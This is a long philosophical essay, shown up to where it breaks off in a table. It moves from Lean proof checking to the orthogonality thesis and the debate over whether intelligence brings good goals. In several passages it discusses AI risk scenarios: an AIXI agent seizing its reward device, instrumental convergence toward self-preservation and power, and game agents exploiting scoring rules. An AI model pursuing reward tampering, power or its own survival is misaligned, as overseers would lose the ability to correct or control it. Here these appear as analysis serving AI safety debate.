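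Lean is a language in which every definition and proof step must be explicit. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small program at its centre, the kernel, must check each proof before Lean accepts it. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People expect logic gates to enforce such rules on thinking in general, but programmers had to write the kernel to enforce them on proofs.

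Checking each step lets a fairly reliable reasoner complete a far longer argument than it could unaided. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that a 1,000-step proof has no errors is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. If a checker catches every bad step and the model tries that step again, the model needs about 1,010 attempts on average to complete all 1,000 steps. This calculation is rough, because real errors aren't independent and some can't be fixed just by trying again.

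The checker can't supply the argument, though. Lean would accept a thousand valid steps that don't help prove the theorem, such as Minsky's endless supply of truths like "P or not P". The model has to choose steps that do help, and it learns to do this mainly in training. No programmer wrote a rule for proving Valiant's conjecture, just as none wrote the two methods Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add.

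OpenAI's release of mathematics in October 2026 shows how far training goes without this help. The company published 722 papers, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since had to retract three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, which a complete Lean proof would have exposed.

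The first weak point in checking is the statement of the theorem. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The code doesn't exclude zero, so its statement is false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A more awkward problem is that a flawless proof may prove something other than what the paper announces. The code accompanying around 38 of OpenAI's papers doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

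Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct, because an AI may change the argument while translating it. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A valid Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement matches it.

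The kernel is also a program and can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had left out a check, so it accepted an argument that was not a proof. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving the bug report. Every gate followed its truth table both here, where the mistake was in software, and in the Pentium, where it was built into the chip.

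Lean's developers have since added more kernels, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. When Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche and a separately written kernel both accepted all of it (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

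Logic gates neither guarantee logical reasoning nor prevent it. Chips made of ordinary logic gates ran the model that incorrectly described how it adds, the kernel that accepted a false disproof, and the models that wrote millions of lines of valid proof.

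## The paperclip maximiser and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The models that wrote those proofs can evidently reason very well. The second step of the popular inference is that such a reasoner would also choose reasonable goals. The usual counterexample is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It plans better than any person and knows that people find its goal ridiculous, but it keeps making paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the example to Bostrom's 2003 work.

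### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012) named this general idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could in principle exist. A highly intelligent agent could be kind, or it could want to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

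Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, use it in a richer sense in which certain preferences are irrational in themselves. If being intelligent included having sensible goals, the thesis would be false by definition, but a paperclip maximiser would be just as capable. Bostrom chose the narrower meaning because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do.

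Bostrom adds several caveats. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with the machinery that makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can modify itself and has an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he says he is claiming only logical possibility. It might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

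### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

On Hume's theory, a machine that became intelligent enough to discover what is right wouldn't be moved to act by that discovery alone. Intelligence therefore couldn't improve the machine's goals in the most obvious way, by changing its beliefs. A paperclip maximiser might believe that melting down a hospital's beds is wrong, just as it believes that the beds are made of steel, and neither belief would stop it.

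Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. One is that an agent could have desires strong enough to override any belief that motivates by itself. People often act against their moral beliefs, as when someone who sincerely thinks eating meat is wrong still orders steak. The same reply applies to moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right always gives a person at least some motivation to do it, because a stronger motive can override that motivation.

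Alternatively, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully grasp without caring about them, grasping them might take some faculty that prediction and planning don't need. This is a little hard to accept of a machine that could predict in detail what every moral philosopher would say about a case, but a defender can answer that predicting moral judgements isn't the same as grasping moral facts.

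Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, in which case theories about how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply. One would then have to explain what it means for the system to have a final goal. The natural way to do this is to look at which outcomes it reliably brings about.

To refute the thesis by appeal to moral knowledge, a critic therefore has to establish that intelligence brings moral beliefs, that those beliefs would motivate any intelligent system, and that this motivation would outweigh the system's other motivations. The argument does not show that Hume was right.

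### One search routine, several goals

A toy example shows how the same machinery can serve opposite goals. A planning program runs a building that contains a clinic and a workshop. Its search routine finds three plans and predicts the results of each.

| Plan | Patients treated | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 |
| Y | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 5 | 200 |

The program then applies a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and picks the plan with the highest number. Write p for patients and c for paperclips. If the utility function is u = p, the program picks X. If an engineer replaces it with u = c, the program picks Z, although the search and the predictions do not change. With u = p × c, the program picks the compromise plan Y, which scores 3,000, against 900 for X and 1,000 for Z.

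Now suppose the engineer buys a faster computer, and the deeper search turns up two more plans.

| Plan | Patients treated | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| W | 95 | 5 |
| V | 0 | 900 |

The patient-treating program switches from X to W and treats five more people. The paperclip program switches from Z to V and makes 700 more paperclips. Both have become better planners without changing their goals. For the clinic, the paperclip program has become worse, because it now treats nobody. Before the extra searching, it had already predicted that Z would treat 85 fewer people than X. Searching further did not make it take patients into account, because its utility function does not include the number of people treated.

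Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's version of the idea, connects this to another of Hume's observations, that statements about what is differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. How many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most are both questions of fact. An agent can answer them without considering what ought to happen, and on this view a paperclip maximiser only needs to answer questions of fact.

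The example assumes that the goal is a separate part of the machine, so an engineer can replace it without changing anything else. Some real programs have this structure. If someone reversed the sign of every score in Deep Blue's evaluation formula, including the scores for checkmate, the same search would play to lose. Classical decision theory also separates what an agent knows from what it values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this separation, arguing that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is never free of values.

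That is a good reason not to take the planner as a model of every mind. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because he claims only that certain agents could exist, and programs with separable goals plainly do exist. But a planner with five plans is much simpler than a superintelligence, and a mind that has to revise its whole picture of the world may not be able to keep its goal separate from those revisions.

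### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) gives the most detailed argument for the thesis and tries to avoid relying on a separate utility function. He begins by observing that great scientists have had all sorts of characters, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. This is suggestive at best, since he chose the examples himself and all of them were human.

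He then concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient could hardly have become highly intelligent, or stayed so. An agent also could not function if the description of its goal filled five planets, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong excludes goals of both kinds and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He leaves aside moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, because he regards which motivations people could give an AI as a mainly empirical question.

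His argument starts from agents with unlimited computing power, and in particular from AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each moment AIXI receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. It begins with no knowledge of the world and chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit what has happened so far.
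2. It gives each surviving program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts four times as much as a 12-bit one.
3. It works out how much future reward these programs predict for each possible strategy, averages the predictions by weight, and takes the first action of the best strategy.

The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for. AIXI would become superb at getting paperclips made if a device rewarded it for paperclips, and at running a hospital if the device rewarded it for patients treated. Armstrong calls it the best reward-seeker in theory, up to a constant. Nobody could run it, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce an output. A variant called AIXItl avoids this problem by considering only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. It still needs on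 the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps for every decision, which is infeasible even when $l$ is only a few hundred.

AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent, however abstract, must converge on the same goal. It doesn't quite establish the orthogonality thesis, however, because AIXI maximises a reward number that it receives as input. If an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips found a way to seize the device that sends the reward, it would have no further use for paperclips. Arbital acknowledges that AIXItl can care only about its own sensory data and that it would be hard to redesign it to care about something like making diamonds. It replies that the thesis requires only that each goal have a suitable design, not that every design suit every goal.

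Armstrong next considers agents that could exist in our universe. He imagines a being with AIXI's unlimited resources that tries to design the most effective physically possible machine for achieving some goal G. The designer could not exist, but the argument only requires that the machine could. Anyone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must therefore believe that this designer would fail. They must also believe that a human society would fail even with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

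The thought experiment assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Among all the programs that would fit on a given machine, at least one must be as good at achieving G as any other, so the designer will certainly find something. But the dispute is about whether that program would be highly intelligent, and someone who doubts it will expect the designer's best effort to be disappointing. The example of a human society is more persuasive, because people plainly could devote themselves to making paperclips if somebody paid or threatened them enough. But making paperclips would then be an instrumental goal for them, and the thesis is about final goals.

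Armstrong partly answers this when he discusses machines that people could build. A person with a gun to their head will put all their intelligence into almost any task. An engineer could recreate this situation inside one machine by giving it two parts. One part is capable and cares only about its own survival. The other is simple, measures progress towards G, and threatens to erase the capable part if progress stops. The machine as a whole would pursue G, even though its capable part wouldn't want G for its own sake.

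For superintelligent machines, Armstrong uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions about the world, and does so accurately. He connects it to a more modest AI with goal G, which queries the oracle about the consequences of each action available to it and takes the one that best serves G. This is a larger version of the clinic-and-workshop planner, with the predictions in one machine and the goal in another. If the orthogonality thesis is false, Armstrong argues, oracles must be impossible. That would be odd, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions.

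Armstrong's opponents could argue for either "convergence" or "incompleteness". Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence people might design would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong thinks this very unlikely, because designers who wanted some other goal would do everything they could to prevent the change, and all of them would have to fail. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it began to feed the hungry. Incompleteness is the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach but many remain. Armstrong grants that his arguments work less well against this claim, although it would be enough on its own to refute the orthogonality thesis. He also says that he hasn't proved the thesis for the machines people could actually build.

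### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's version addresses the difference between wanting paperclips for money and wanting them for their own sake. On Arbital, he imagines an alien credibly offering us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to grow food and do scientific research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. According to the weak form of the thesis, since the problem is solvable, some possible agent would solve it without being paid, simply because it wants paperclips. According to the strong form, this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and building it is no harder than working out how to get paperclips. The names "Weak Orthogonality" and "Strong Orthogonality" come from Jessica Taylor's essay *the obliqueness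 thesis*.

Both forms leave out goals that nobody could pursue effectively, however much they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once.

The weak form could be true and the strong form false if any sufficiently reflective mind would notice that paperclips are pointless and lose interest in them. A paperclip maximiser could then exist only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing, and the blind spot might make it worse at thinking about other things. People working for the alien's money would not have this handicap, so they would outperform the maximiser, which Yudkowsky's strong form rules out.

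In the discussion attached to the entry, he proposed more precisely that a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced in its technology. He was 99% confident of this. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought 99% was much too high even for a standard of 50% efficiency, though he would have called that weaker claim very likely. He also said that if the thesis failed for some goal, that goal seemed much more likely to be human values than paperclips. For instance, powerful systems might be able to stably pursue only goals about their own sensory data. That would be bad news, although people who hope the thesis is false usually expect machines to turn out kind.

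### What logic gates add

One argument for the orthogonality thesis relies only on hardware. Enough NAND gates can realise any finite truth table. Suppose a machine's observations and memory together come to n bits. For each of the $2^n$ possible combinations, some output leads to the most paperclips on average. A list of these outputs is a truth table, which some circuit of gates computes. A perfect paperclip maximiser is therefore possible, and so is a perfect maximiser of anything else that can be measured.

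This answers the claim that logic gates themselves rule out foolish goals, but it shows little else, because most tables with even 1,000 bits of input would take more hardware than anyone could build. A practical paperclip maximiser would need a circuit far smaller than its table. The strong form of the thesis implies that this circuit need be no more complicated than one for a nicer goal of similar difficulty. Functional completeness has no bearing on whether such a small circuit exists or whether the strong form is true.

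The argument from hardware also proves too much. Gates can just as easily make a machine that always answers 5 when someone asks for 2 + 2, but nobody concludes that a mind's arithmetic is independent of its intelligence. Arbital discusses a similar objection to the argument that the space of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips. Yudkowsky grants that, to a sceptic, the argument from vastness supports at most an "ultraweak" form of the thesis, but he thinks his other arguments escape the objection. A machine that really believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount its steel and plan badly, but wanting paperclips doesn't make a machine worse at counting.

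Possibility comes cheap in another way as well. An earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, *General purpose intelligence*, points out that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions counts as maximising some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a recipe for constructing one. Let $\pi(s)$ be whatever the agent does in situation s, and define the reward for an action a as

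$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent always gets the maximum score because the rule assigns that score to whatever the agent does. This method works even for a creature that only twitches, an example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

Behaviour doesn't determine which goal an agent has. The NAND umbrella device takes an umbrella except when its owner is going out in the rain. One could describe it as seeking to get its owner wet and always choosing the right action for that, or as seeking the sensible result and always choosing the wrong action, because both descriptions give the same truth table. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were studying how a machine might learn people's preferences by watching them, proved that any behaviour fits any reward function if one may assume any method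 of planning. They also argue that preferring simpler explanations won't fix this, because reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

Armstrong uses an informal test on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A paperclip maximiser, for example, should still end up with paperclips if somebody locks the workshop or the steel runs out. This test is more demanding than fitting some utility function, which even a twitching creature does. If that were enough to have a goal, the orthogonality thesis would be true of such creatures and hardly worth stating. A machine needs skill at planning to pass Armstrong's test in a wide range of situations, and the existence of suitable logic gates doesn't show that this skill can be combined with every goal.

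### From possible to likely

Critics object that people who worry about AI often make the easily defended claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, then talk as though they had shown that a real one will probably have a bad goal or an effectively random one. The name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easier to confuse possibility with likelihood, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals can also suggest that all goals are about equally probable.

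Bostrom's thesis would still be true if intelligence and goals were closely related in the machines that people actually build. Either developers' choices or the learning process could produce such a relationship. A manufacturer could build umbrella devices with any of the 16 truth tables, but shops would mostly stock AND, because most customers want to stay dry. AI developers likewise have strong reasons to build systems that people will want to use. Some skills may also be hard to learn without acquiring certain motives; perhaps a machine can't model social life well without developing something like a sense of responsibility.

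Bostrom writes that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. That was a natural guess in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand, since "calculate pi" takes far fewer lines than a full account of human welfare. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so the length of a goal's description is a poor guide to how easily a model will acquire it.

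Defenders reply that the thesis was only ever meant to be about possibility. Arbital describes it as a claim about which designs are possible, which implies nothing about what researchers will want to make. Its purpose is to refute claims of inevitability, including pessimistic ones, such as that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival. On this view, people can build a nice AI, but if they get it wrong, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. Armstrong, too, treats the thesis in practice mainly as a warning that designers should not count on intelligence to result in good goals.

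The reply fairly represents what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about the thesis itself, but it doesn't justify citing the thesis as evidence that AI will probably go wrong. Someone who never supposed that intelligence guarantees good goals, and who expects careful training to work, can accept the thesis without becoming more worried. In Tarsney's reconstruction of the case for catastrophe, orthogonality supports only the claim that a very intelligent system isn't sure to have the goals we want. The case also needs the claims that it is hard to reliably give a machine the right values, that machines tend by default to seek power, and that a superhuman machine that sought power would be disastrous for people.

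The claim about power rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Both the clinic's planner and the workshop's would do better with a larger building, and neither could do anything after someone switched it off. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that wanted only digits of pi might therefore compete with people for energy and materials without any ill will towards them. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it, or one that forgoes knowledge because acquiring it would take too much effort. Other philosophers, including Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, doubt that anyone has shown that power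 itself is such a goal. Tarsney tested the idea mathematically by asking whether an agent with a randomly chosen utility function would usually favour the option that gave it more power. He found "at least an element of truth" in the idea, but he also proved that, without knowing an agent's final goals, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power, so the idea predicts less than it seems to. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

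## Parfit's hedonist and whether a goal can be irrational

Someone can accept that a machine could be superb at achieving its goals and still object that some goals are irrational in themselves, so a fully rational machine wouldn't have them. Philosophers often test this idea on an imaginary man from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares a great deal about his future pleasure and pain, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

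Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain this choice. The man knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

### Why Parfit calls the preference irrational

Parfit was arguing against followers of Hume, who think a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a mistaken belief. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines a closely related doctrine, that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends but not in the ends themselves. Parfit replied to Hume's followers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing. If nothing about a thing makes it worth wanting, then wanting it is open to criticism even when all of a person's beliefs are true. The hedonist prefers agony simply because it will come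 on a Tuesday, and Parfit says this is no reason to prefer it.

This criticism doesn't apply to most odd desires. Parfit doesn't think it irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk. A person may even prefer the worse of two pains as a penance, or to become tougher. He calls the wish to have parsley on the moon, an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He condemns drawing an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. Another of his imaginary characters cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months. A third gives generously to disaster victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. These attitudes are cruder versions of common ones, so Parfit thinks we can't dismiss them as too bizarre to discuss.

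Parfit's argument rests on the judgement that "it will be on a Tuesday" is not a reason. Most people share this judgement, but someone who thinks all reasons come from desires can answer that the man's desire gives him one. The question is still open. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks what could make such basic desires subject to reasoned criticism. He argues that the answer he gave in a book thirty years earlier was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

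### Street's defence

*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Sharon Street, argues that the man is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Street distinguishes a man whose preferences change every Tuesday from one whose preferences never change. Richard Chappell describes and criticises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

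The changing man is closer to Parfit's description. On Monday he is content with the Tuesday operation, but at midnight he begins to regret it. Street points out that he is effectively at war with himself, because on other days he plots against his Tuesday self, who then tries to undo the plot. Suppose the operation would cause 9 units of pain on a Tuesday and 2 on a Wednesday. On Monday he counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and the Wednesday pain as 2, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, going ahead counts as 9, moving the operation to Wednesday counts as 2, and moving it to the following Tuesday counts as 0. He postpones it for a week, and does the same every week, so he never has the operation. If he foresees this on Monday, he can make the booking impossible to cancel. He may be an excellent planner at every moment and still use much of his skill to undo his own plans.

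The unchanging man has no such conflict, because he doesn't care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. A single utility function describes him:

$$u = -(\text{total pain on all days except Tuesdays})$$

Street calls her version of this man Indy. At regular intervals, which happen to fall on Tuesdays, he by nature feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. Pain that doesn't bother Indy isn't suffering in the ordinary sense, so it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations on the days when he won't mind them.

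Chappell objects that this changes the case. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference follows a real difference in how pain feels, rather than the name of the day. To test whether the day itself matters to him, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when the machine will prevent him from detaching himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

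Chappell is right that Indy is a poor defence of Parfit's man, who minds pain on Tuesdays as much as on any other day. But his verdict on an Indy who chooses Tuesday relies on the same intuition as Parfit's. Someone who always made that choice and never regretted it would not be contradicting any of his own beliefs or preferences, however mad those preferences seemed.

### What Bostrom's answer concedes

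In his 2012 paper, Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational. He needs only the weaker claim that the man could be intelligent. The man could predict and plan faultlessly while lacking some sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason". This is easier to accept if the man's preferences never change, since a man whose preferences do change keeps undoing his earlier plans.

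The answer protects the orthogonality thesis by excluding substantive rationality from it. Bostrom can therefore agree that a paperclip maximiser would be deeply irrational, and nobody can use the thesis to show that all goals are equally reasonable. He gives up little that he needs, because an irrational goal in Parfit's sense doesn't make a machine any less powerful. But the concession matters to anyone who takes "intelligence and goals are independent" to mean that wisdom and goals are independent, which Bostrom did not argue.

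### The argument from moral truth

A critic can try to close this gap by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire good goals because it would discover what is right. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths and sincerely judge acts to be right or wrong accordingly.
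3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it (moral internalism).
4. In a superintelligence, this motivation would outweigh any that conflicted with it.

It follows that a superintelligence would do what is right. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), attributes a version of this argument to Olle Häggström, who combined realism and internalism with the claim that people can know moral truths. An online post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, concludes more cautiously that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. Its author admits in a footnote that other motives could in principle outweigh a moral one.

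Dung reports that in a large 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, as Dung notes.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog returns to Parfit's man in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He argues that if the man became fully rational, he would start caring about Tuesdays, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, he thinks a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He adds that a machine able to take over the world would have to know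 calculus and understand that nobody can be a married bachelor, and that if it can discover abstract truths like these, it should be able to discover moral ones too. He thinks moral realism is about 85% likely and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

The example is a poor fit for the conclusion Bentham's Bulldog draws from it. Parfit's man already knows every ordinary fact that bears on his choice, so greater intelligence would leave him with nothing to correct. If he is still irrational, then a person can reason well about the world and have a senseless goal, which is what Bostrom claims. Bentham's Bulldog can reply that the man is missing the fact that pain on a Tuesday is as worth avoiding as pain on any other day. But he would then have to show that learning this fact would change what the man wants, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with calculus also has a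 weakness. A machine that gets its calculus wrong will detect that its predictions fail, but nothing that happens in a paperclip factory will give it evidence that paperclips aren't worth making.

### Dung's reply to internalism

Dung sets aside weaker versions of internalism, on which a moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so the argument would fail on those versions. He assumes the strong version for the sake of argument and denies the second premise instead.

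His reply uses the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but never feels any pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "wrong" to mean only "what people call wrong". In the same way, a machine could explain perfectly why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows this and implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

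Dung's reply succeeds against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, since a rule about how to use a word can't stop a machine from doing anything. A critic who answers that the machine isn't really superintelligent, because it and the professor lack some moral knowledge, only makes superintelligence moral by definition. A stronger objection is that truly grasping a moral fact motivates any mind. Dung's reply doesn't refute this objection, which is about how minds work rather than what words mean. But the critic would need evidence for it, and internalism as most philosophers discuss it doesn't provide any.

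### Aaronson on education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects the practical form of the orthogonality thesis because accepting it would mean he could no longer regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". Education, he says, has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and helped to bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. At most he accepts a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals can be separated, but that this normally takes some effort. He grants that a machine could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal, but he denies that this possibility is trivial.

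One of Aaronson's examples is the Second World War. He says the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies had a long list of great scientists, many of them Jewish. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals. The Nazis drove Jewish scientists out of their jobs, and those scientists didn't need exceptional minds to see that Hitler was their enemy. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically.

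The abolition of slavery is a better example, because learning what slaves endured did change people's minds. But those people could already feel sympathy, and the new knowledge led them to feel it for slaves. Someone can therefore believe that education improves human beings and also that some possible minds would learn the same facts and not care. Aaronson's objection is stronger as a claim about which machines people are likely to build. He points out that ChatGPT doesn't obviously have a single goal, and suggests that future systems may have partial or changeable goals. He thinks that if one of those goals is the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out turning people into paperclips.

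### Dung's reply on moral reasoning

Other critics make a similar argument without relying on history. Moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a machine that is better than people at everything else should also be better at ethics. It should then recognise that making paperclips isn't a worthwhile goal and give it up. Dung accepts everything except that the machine would give up the goal. A superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to moral questions, but the orthogonality thesis concerns what it wants. If it wants only paperclips, changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to change. In a shorter summary of his article, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the opposing side, so the change would be bad given what he wants now.

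People sometimes rethink their deepest aims, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. A machine's goal may be more like the human need for food and air, which nobody loses through reasoning. Or machines may differ from people in that something other than their own reasoning fixes their goals.

The reply shows that moral skill doesn't guarantee moral motives, provided that only an agent's existing goals can move it. That assumption is close to Hume's theory of motivation, which these critics tend to reject. The reply also assumes that the machine already has its bad goal, just as the footballer already supports his team. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, is concerned with how a machine comes to have goals. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If they do, a machine that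 became very intelligent would normally have acquired decent motives as it learned, and engineers couldn't easily remove them without damaging its other abilities.

Dung answers this more directly in discussing reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to score highly under almost any scoring rule, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this earned points, though the game wasn't meant to be played that way. In these systems, skill does not depend on having a sensible goal. But playing a video game takes a much narrower range of abilities than a superintelligence would have. Dung leaves open whether training could produce that full range under every scoring rule, and Railton's suggestion is a reason to doubt it.

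### What people expect of intelligent machines

Psychologists have measured how common the belief behind these arguments is. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants. In the five main experiments, British volunteers read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, then rated that character, mostly on seven-point scales. Some compared descriptions of high and low intelligence. Others rated the same character before and after a breakthrough that raised its intelligence from very low to superhuman.

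The last three experiments defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's meaning. They also split morality into two parts. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect of greater intelligence |
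|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | High or low intelligence, or high or low morality | Higher morality ratings for Tom and the AI |
| 1b | 739 | Before and after a breakthrough in intelligence or morality | Morality up 0.2 points for Tom, 1.1 for the AI |
| 2a | 353 | High or low ability to achieve goals | Higher competence and motivation ratings for both |
| 2b | 362 | Before and after a breakthrough in that ability | Competence up 2.4 for Tom, 2.5 for the AI; motivation up 0.8 for Tom, 1.8 for the AI |
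| 3 | 365 | Direct questions about what the breakthrough would change | Both expected to rise, competence more than motivation |

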